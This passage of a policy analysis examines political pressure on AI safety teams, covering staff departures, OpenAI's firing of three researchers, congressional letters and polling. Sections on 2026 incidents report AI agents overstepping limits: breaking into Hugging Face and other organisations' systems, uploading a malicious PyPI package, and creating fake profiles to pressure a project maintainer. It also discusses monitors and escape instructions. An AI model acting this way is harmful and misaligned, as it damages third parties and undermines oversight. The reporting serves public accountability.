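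The White House endorsed outside assessment in a weaker form. On 29 September, eleven days after Sacks's post, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says the steps might later become law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other."

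In early December the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could probably satisfy the accord with a short review by an accounting firm. That would be much less than the forum had asked for and closer to Sacks's view that developers should look after safety themselves. There is no evidence that his post caused the difference.

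The deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Emil Michael, who has called effective altruism dangerous, is one of the task force's vice-chairmen, so he will have some influence over how companies choose their auditors. If he wanted to keep METR out, he could tell a company so privately, without needing a subpoena or a new law.

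## Safety staff cuts and departures inside AI companies

AI safety teams were losing people long before David Sacks compared evaluators to trust and safety staff. OpenAI closed three safety-related teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and in the autumn of 2026 it fired three safety researchers. People who explained why they left OpenAI or Anthropic mostly blamed competition and the rush to release products, and rarely mentioned politicians.

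### The end of Superalignment

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever criticised nobody and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. He had led the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman the year before (Fortune, 2024), so his departure may have had as much to do with that fight as with the team's work.

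Later reporting supports Leike's complaint. According to Tech Brew's summary, an investigation by The New Yorker found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI's promise covered four years, so it could have intended to provide more later, but that would have done little to help researchers who needed it in 2024. Altman replied to Leike, "he's right we have a lot more to do". In a joint statement, Altman and Brockman (2024) said that there was no proven playbook for developing such powerful AI and that OpenAI would keep doing safety research.

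Other researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) in August that he estimated about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) and about 16 remained. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it.

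He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on these risks the company would publish. This influence is the closest thing to political pressure in the 2024 departures. But the lobbyists worked for OpenAI, and they were probably more worried about new regulation than about accusations of censorship.

OpenAI closed two more teams without a public quarrel. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI moved his team's members to other departments. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) reported in February that the company had also closed its Mission Alignment team, 16 months after creating it, and absorbed it into other groups. Reorganising a team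 doesn't necessarily end its work, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of it continues.

The reasons people give for leaving may also be incomplete. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

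### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had connections to safety work outside the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, another evaluator. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

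OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers and said a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that this was a pretext and that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

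The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, which could help someone steal a model. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. If those messages are gone, neither side may be able to prove its case.

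The firings could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the rules. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company used to encourage safety staff to draw on outside experts. They say that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." A safety researcher who reads about the phone checks may well stop calling METR, even about matters the rules allow.

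The law offers such a researcher little protection. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

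The politicians who got involved sided with the researchers. On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

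The letter also repeated a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the report is accurate, pressure to meet release dates weakened safety work in this case more than any politician did.

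Jim Jordan had demanded Stanford researchers' messages because he thought the researchers were censors, while Casar wanted OpenAI to explain itself because he thought its researchers were being silenced. Casar's party was in the minority, so he couldn't follow his letter with a subpoena as Jordan had.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

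He mainly criticizes OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He doesn't think new laws would be enough.

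OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company that fixes each problem after a release also continues to improve them. TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals.

### Coxon, Benton and Bengio

The most widely read resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and not on a safety team. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

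Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with him. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In 2025 Casey Newton had waited for a trust and safety leader to criticise the platforms on the record, but none did. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) noted that Hubinger, by contrast, had said this in public and was still in his job.

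Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He was moving to METR, an outside evaluator, because he thought independent checks would do more good. Counting only Anthropic's staff would make his move look like a loss for safety.

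Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants many more people to make that kind of choice. Bengio (2026) says in his October essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the companies have lowered the priority of safety research, and that their safety work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He blames shareholders, the pursuit of profit, and competition between companies and between countries. He is also recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit, which the Canadian and German governments had just promised more than $200 million.

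Bengio acknowledges that the best argument for staying is that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most worried people all leave, those who remain may object less to a premature launch. But staying helps only if managers listen, and the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that they sometimes don't.

Government policy plays some part in this race. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration is keen for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. That probably makes it harder for a company to slow down. Benton adds that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed to hold back together. These political obstacles to safety work differ from a campaign against the people who do it. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep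 up with each other, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Where safety work grew

The same companies also took expensive safety measures in 2026. After their models broke out of test environments that summer, both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In September OpenAI cancelled its newest model, Astra 6.1, because of problems found in testing, and then stopped training its most advanced models. It also warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have acted against them. Anthropic hired METR to investigate its own incidents.

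OpenAI deserves only partial credit for openness. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. In late October it reported that its new monitors would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. But that test replayed an attack OpenAI already understood, which is easier to catch than a new one.

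Officials were also mostly pushing AI companies to do more on safety. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for hacking by the company's agents. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House accord also commits its signatories to having internal safety monitoring teams. Political pressure may therefore make some safety teams larger, though a company could comply by giving existing staff a new title.

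### Why headcounts can't show the cause

If a senator called OpenAI's safety staff censors in 2027 and a third of them were gone six months later, the senator's attack might not be the cause. OpenAI lost nearly half of one group of safety researchers in 2024 without any such attack, if Kokotajlo's estimate is right. Twitter's mass layoffs also began before the Twitter Files.

Better evidence would be an official's demand that the company remove particular people, or internal messages in which executives discuss the attack. If the company dismissed the staff who write its rules on political answers but kept those who test for hacking, politics would be a more likely cause than cost. The same would be true if a company under attack made cuts and its rivals made none. But nearly all the departures described here were from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to what would be normal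 at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

A steady headcount can be misleading too. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had its staff and both leaders while it received a small fraction of the computing power the company had promised. A campaign could do similar damage without anyone losing a job, if a nervous company stopped its safety researchers from publishing or talking to outsiders.

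## How far the precedent fits AI safety teams

A team can shrink for reasons unrelated to its critics, so the table below lists what happened in each case and the best alternative explanation for it.

| Case | Means of pressure | Target | Formal outcome | Actual effect | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022–23 | Owner's decision, published files | Trust and safety staff | No court found government coercion | 30% fewer trust and safety staff by May 2023; threats against former staff | Debt and losses; layoffs began before the files |
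| Stanford Internet Observatory, 2023–24 | Subpoena, three lawsuits | Academic researchers | Judge dismissed the main suit in 2026 | Election research ended in 2024 | A donor reportedly withdrew |
| University of Washington centre, 2023–26 | Same committee, same main suit | Professors and students | Same dismissal | Work continued | Professors are hard to remove |
| *Murthy v. Missouri*, 2022–26 | Lawsuit | Federal officials | No standing; narrow settlement | Agencies had mostly stopped contacting platforms before the ruling | The pandemic faded |
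| Meta's fact-checkers, 2025 | Trump's threats, House inquiry | Outside news organisations | None | American programme ended | Zuckerberg already disliked it |
| Federal offices and grants, 2025 | Orders, lost funding | Agency staff, academics | Officials needed no court ruling | Four units closed or shrank; some research lost its grants | Many of the cancelled grants concerned diversity |
| Visa policy, 2025–26 | Visa refusals | Foreign researchers and moderators | Judge suspended it in July 2026 | Researchers withdrew from events and reports | None obvious |
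| Letters to developers and "woke AI" order, 2025 | Demands for documents, purchasing rules | AI content policy teams | Purchasing rules issued; no known lawsuit over the letters | Developers published bias tests | Users dislike refusals |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Lost contracts, supply chain risk designation | The company | One win, one loss | Lost military work, kept most other business | A real contract dispute |
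| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Public attacks | Outside evaluators | None | Evaluators gained access | Companies had already promised it |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Employer's decision | Three safety researchers | None | Three lost their jobs | Alleged breach of information rules |

Some targets suffered even though courts sided with them. The clearest example is Stanford, which had spent millions of dollars on lawyers and been out of election research for two years by the time Judge Doughty dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*. The visa policy had faster effects, with foreign researchers taking their names off reports before Judge Boasberg suspended it.

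Only those two cases show cost and exposure doing damage despite the courts. Courts could not have protected Twitter's moderators or Meta's fact-checkers, because neither company was legally required to keep them.

The people who lost their work tended to be those whose work somebody else could end without having to justify the decision. Musk, Stanford, Meta and the heads of the federal agencies all had that power. The University of Washington couldn't easily remove its professors. Anthropic depended on the Pentagon for only part of its business, and it could sue in its own name.

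Eleven cases are too few to estimate odds from, and they aren't a representative sample, because each became a public fight. If a manager quietly dropped a project to avoid such a fight, the table would not include it. The AI cases have also been milder so far. No AI safety researcher has clearly lost a job to a campaign like the one against Stanford, and the three whom OpenAI fired blame the company rather than a politician.

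### What the two kinds of team have in common

Social media trust and safety work and AI safety work are both hard for outsiders to check. The Virality Project tracked vaccine rumours before anyone knew whether they were true, and AI safety researchers have to use ambiguous evidence to explain why a model misbehaved.

Last July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the test environment, had left them connected. Anthropic classed the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures because the models' written reasoning suggested that they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

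Representative Casar (2026) and 21 other House Democrats challenged that classification in a letter to Dario Amodei. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested its explanation another way, for instance by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the test with changes. It's a good question, and most voters couldn't judge the answer. But these politicians suspected the experts of excusing the model too easily, whereas Jim Jordan had accused Stanford's experts of being too strict.

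Private contact with government is another similarity. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes two separate classified briefings that the companies gave to committee staff in April. Both companies were also arranging for federal agencies to use the models. The details of new hacking tools are kept secret for good reasons, but Twitter's weekly meetings with the FBI also seemed reasonable to the people attending them. Outsiders who learn about closed meetings years later tend to assume wrongdoing.

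However, the FBI was sending Twitter other people's posts, while the AI companies used their meetings to describe their own products. The two cases would be much more alike if an official privately asked a developer to make its model refuse to answer a lawful political question.

AI safety is at least as open to complaints about shared money and staff as disinformation research was. Charities with a stake in Anthropic's success fund the groups that evaluate it, and researchers such as Joe Benton move between companies and evaluators. These ties are fair grounds for doubting a finding. Such ties don't seem to have ended anyone's work by themselves in the cases above, but they would give a respectable reason to an executive or official who already wanted to drop an evaluator.

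AI safety teams resemble trust and safety teams most closely in that both depend on the company's owner. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got most of the computing power the company had promised it, and could do nothing about it. Even leaders who sincerely worry about AI may not keep supporting their safety teams. Mark Zuckerberg doubled Facebook's safety and security staff, but within eight years he was complaining about censorship.

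An owner can also satisfy critics by conceding little. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) argues that lawyers for Google and Meta knew how to write letters that Jordan's side would read as a victory while signalling something very different. Google's letter certainly required few changes at YouTube. A safety team may survive an attack if its employer can give critics something it values less than the team, such as a statement of regret.

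Finally, hostile readers can get the internal records of both kinds of team. In October, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission wanted the two companies' records on those incidents. Nine days later, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

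AI safety teams may be especially vulnerable to selective quotation, because their job includes imagining the worst their product could do. But their records could also help them, whereas Twitter's files embarrassed its moderators with their own words. If two OpenAI employees did warn executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, publishing those warnings would reflect badly on the executives.

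### Where the comparison breaks down

People who disagree about politics can usually agree that a break-in is harmful. According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026), one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package that reached 15 real systems to PyPI, a public library of software. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. In a British government test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online profiles and used them to pressure a person overseeing an open-source project.

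Vykhrest (2025) draws the same contrast in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, based on experience on TikTok's safety teams. Social media mostly amplified what users wrote, whereas advanced AI systems generate material, make decisions and act. That makes it harder to describe a safety test as an attack on someone's opinion.

Biological weapons fit this argument less well. The danger is graver, but the case for safeguards rests more on forecasts, and the safeguards restrict what a legitimate scientist can ask. A sceptic could describe a refusal to discuss a virus as experts suppressing information because of a prediction. Critics made a similar charge against the Virality Project.

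AI executives also warn about their own products, which social media executives rarely did. This should make it harder for critics to portray safety staff as activists who have taken control of a company against its leaders' wishes. But the president has largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). The warnings haven't won the companies much trust either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

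A bigger difference is that American officials want AI tested. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Sam Altman for a briefing on 3 August, The Next Web reports, and the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI shutdown. A company that refused could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Twitter's misinformation staff had no comparable support in Washington. However, officials may not care who runs the tests, so a company could satisfy them with an outside audit and still neglect its own researchers.

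Developers also build much of their safety work into a model's training. Meta could stop showing fact-checkers' labels without changing anything else about Facebook. Taking refusals out of a trained model is harder, but a determined owner could probably do it, since Anthropic has run models without their standard safeguards in tests.

Building safety into training also exposes AI safety teams to an accusation that moderators never faced, that their work could hamper the military. Newsday reported that at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, the Republican John McGuire worried that an AI system could stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusion about "moral" behaviour. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" gives officials who share that worry some legal support.

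### Public opinion by party

Most Republicans distrusted fact-checkers before Meta dropped them. AI regulation starts from a much better position, although Democrats are consistently more worried than Republicans. All of these figures come from September and October 2026:

| Share who say | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | Navigator Research |
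| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | – | 54% | AP-NORC |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |
| They feel more anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 39% | 34% | Navigator Research |

The first and last rows come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found that nearly two-thirds of voters want the government to regulate AI. A sceptic might distrust Navigator's questions because it advises progressive campaigners, but conservatives often cite Rasmussen. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If Republicans made up about 30% of respondents, more than half of them must have agreed, even if every other respondent agreed too.

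The parties differ most on how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows Democrats almost twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious. The parties also weigh those risks differently against foreign competition. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. Accusing safety teams of helping China would therefore probably work better with Republicans than accusing them of censorship.

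Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% of adults trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats, but it polled voters rather than all adults, so the two results may not conflict. AI is also becoming more important to voters. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the government rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% by October 2026. Support for more regulation rose from 60% to 66% over the same period. Politicians have more to gain from taking sides on a subject that voters care about, so today's broad agreement may not last.

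These polls are also poor evidence of public support for safety teams inside companies. When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts and 21% picked AI companies. Public support might protect an independent evaluator such as METR, but in-house researchers work for AI companies, which far fewer respondents picked.

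### The Democrats' letters and the incoming Congress

In the second half of 2026, House Democrats asked AI companies for information they had no power to demand. Greg Casar's office sent three letters on 10 August. One was a request to Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The other two went to OpenAI, with 23 questions and 29 signatures, and to Anthropic, with 17 questions and 22 signatures. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes all the signatories of the two company letters as Democrats.

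In both letters, the signatories asked the companies to publish the logs of their incidents and to answer by 24 August. Some questions went well beyond those incidents. The signatories asked OpenAI whether any model had left instructions to help future versions escape its constraints, and asked both companies how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted boundaries.

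OpenAI and Anthropic replied but didn't release the logs. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called both answers insufficient and asked again, setting a deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including the one about how often its models had exceeded their boundaries.

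In the August letters, the companies were asked whether anyone had warned them of the risk. According to Constantin, OpenAI's reply of 31 August didn't mention the two employees who had reportedly done so, and the Democrats complained about this in their October letter on the fired researchers. They also asked OpenAI in that letter to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed.

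Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will be able to demand answers once they take control on 3 January 2027. On election night Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, issued a statement that read only "Lawyer up." Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, puts Democrats on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House. The firm expects subpoenas early in the year, after committees have organised and adopted their rules.

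AI safety will compete with many other subjects. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) mentions the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the war with Iran and Trump's business interests. Several of the technology investigations concern chips, energy or the administration's ties to companies:

- Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list several Republicans who were also asking how Nvidia came to reinstate its chief executive.
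- Committees are likely to examine the energy costs of data centres and exports of advanced chips.
- In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon and technology companies for their military AI contracts and what protections they contained against domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026). Anthropic lost its military business over the same two subjects.

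On safety, Casar still wants AI executives to testify under oath. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts will propose a law requiring independent experts to test leading models, and another clarifying when companies are liable for what their systems do. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices. They also wanted companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to a Lofgren press release that Targeted News Service carried.

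Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Morrison Foerster therefore expects hearings and demands for information instead of comprehensive legislation. Jordan used the same tools, which work by exposing people.

### Whether subpoenas would protect safety staff

An employer would think harder about firing a researcher who had raised an alarm if a committee could make the chief executive explain the decision under oath. Subpoenas could also uncover warnings that a company had left out of a voluntary reply. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns clients that they can be criminally liable for false statements in congressional inquiries.

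But a committee that obtains a company's records controls what happens to them. The same firm tells clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, and expects committee reports to guide state attorneys general and possibly lawyers suing the companies. Committees don't consider themselves bound by the confidentiality of legal advice, though in practice they often compromise. Even a committee that meant to help could publish a safety researcher's frank message about a colleague or a politician in its report.

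A full answer to the questions in Casar's October letter about the three fired researchers could identify outsiders who trusted that their conversations would stay private. His August letter to Anthropic is a better model. In it, he asks for timelines, test instructions, monitoring arrangements and any warnings the company received, and he names no employee except Amodei.

Democratic subpoenas would probably give safety staff some protection from their employers in 2027 but make them look more partisan afterwards. If only Democrats call safety researchers as witnesses, Republicans will have a reason to treat them as opponents when power changes hands again. Josh Hawley's hearing with METR's president shows that Republicans will invite such witnesses too. State officials are also less divided by party than Congress. Brenna Bird, Iowa's Republican attorney general, led the August demand that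 OpenAI preserve its records, and a Democrat has now won her office.

### Possible safeguards

One way to reduce the risk is to keep AI content policy separate from work on dangerous capabilities, with different managers and separate public reports. A team that works only on dangerous capabilities gives critics less to attack. The best evidence for this approach is that the federal AI testing centre kept its cyber and biological tests in 2025 despite Howard Lutnick's complaints of censorship.

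Separation has drawbacks, however. Vykhrest argues almost the opposite, that safety depends on having technical staff work with ethicists, governance experts and other specialists throughout development. Some problems, such as how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager, need both kinds of expertise. Separation also reassures outsiders only if they know about it, and nobody outside Twitter knew that the employees who dealt with politicians had no say over enforcement.

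Companies could also publish their contacts with government. Vykhrest thinks failures will come out anyway, so a company can only choose between disclosing them and having somebody leak them. The Election Integrity Partnership is the closest thing to a test of this advice, and its results were mixed. Jordan quoted its published report against it, but its underlying records helped the researchers in *Hines v. Stamos*. A regular log of what officials asked for and what the company did would probably be more useful than a summary, because readers could check it. A log couldn't cover classified briefings, which may be what people most want to know about.

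Legal defence funds have clearer value. Many disinformation researchers held back because they feared lawsuits, even though nobody had sued them, and a fund that promised to pay their legal costs would ease that fear. It would do less for a team whose employer wanted to get rid of it. Stanford could afford its lawyers and still let the observatory's contracts expire. In AI, individual researchers and small evaluators most need a fund, since Anthropic can pay for its own lawsuits.

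Support from both parties would probably help most, but no one can produce it at will. Voters seem open to it. In a Harvard and Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. The Election Integrity Partnership's experience with the national party committees suggests that inviting both sides isn't enough. An evaluator would do better to recruit some conservatives to its board and staff before it needs them. The advisers and signatories around the evaluators' open letter were fairly varied, but David Sacks still called them "EA minders".

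### Predictions

These predictions concern the period to the end of 2028. Each depends on a condition that may never arise.

1. If political pressure makes a developer cut safety-related work, it will probably cut content policy staff or an outside evaluator before the people who test for hacking and biological risks. A company that ended an evaluator's contract while keeping its own cyber testers would support this. It would count against the prediction if the capability testers went first.

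2. If a senior official attacks a named safety team while its employer needs a contract or regulatory approval, the employer will probably make a quiet concession. The sign to look for is a team that keeps its staff but stops publishing or talking to outsiders. A lawsuit within weeks, like Anthropic's, would be evidence against.

3. If Democratic committees subpoena AI companies' internal messages in 2027, Republicans will later use some of them against the researchers who wrote them. A Republican report or speech quoting researchers below executive rank would confirm this. The prediction would look wrong if Republicans joined the requests, or if the committees published only incident logs and executives' decisions.

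4. If another AI agent does serious damage outside its developer's systems, more Republicans will support compulsory independent testing. Republican co-sponsors for Trahan's bill would be a good sign of this. The opposite reaction is possible, because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during safety tests. If Republican leaders respond by trying to restrict the testers, the prediction has failed.

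5. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic stands, developers that want military work will give the Pentagon models with fewer refusals and contracts with fewer limits. An announced military version with looser safeguards would support this. A new Pentagon contract that openly kept limits like Anthropic's would count against it.

6. If investors lose confidence in AI, companies will cut safety staff without any political campaign. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterm election, partly over fears that spending on AI won't pay off, so this isn't a remote possibility. Similar cuts at several companies, including ones nobody had attacked, would point to money as the cause. If only the companies under political attack made cuts, the social media precedent would be the better explanation.
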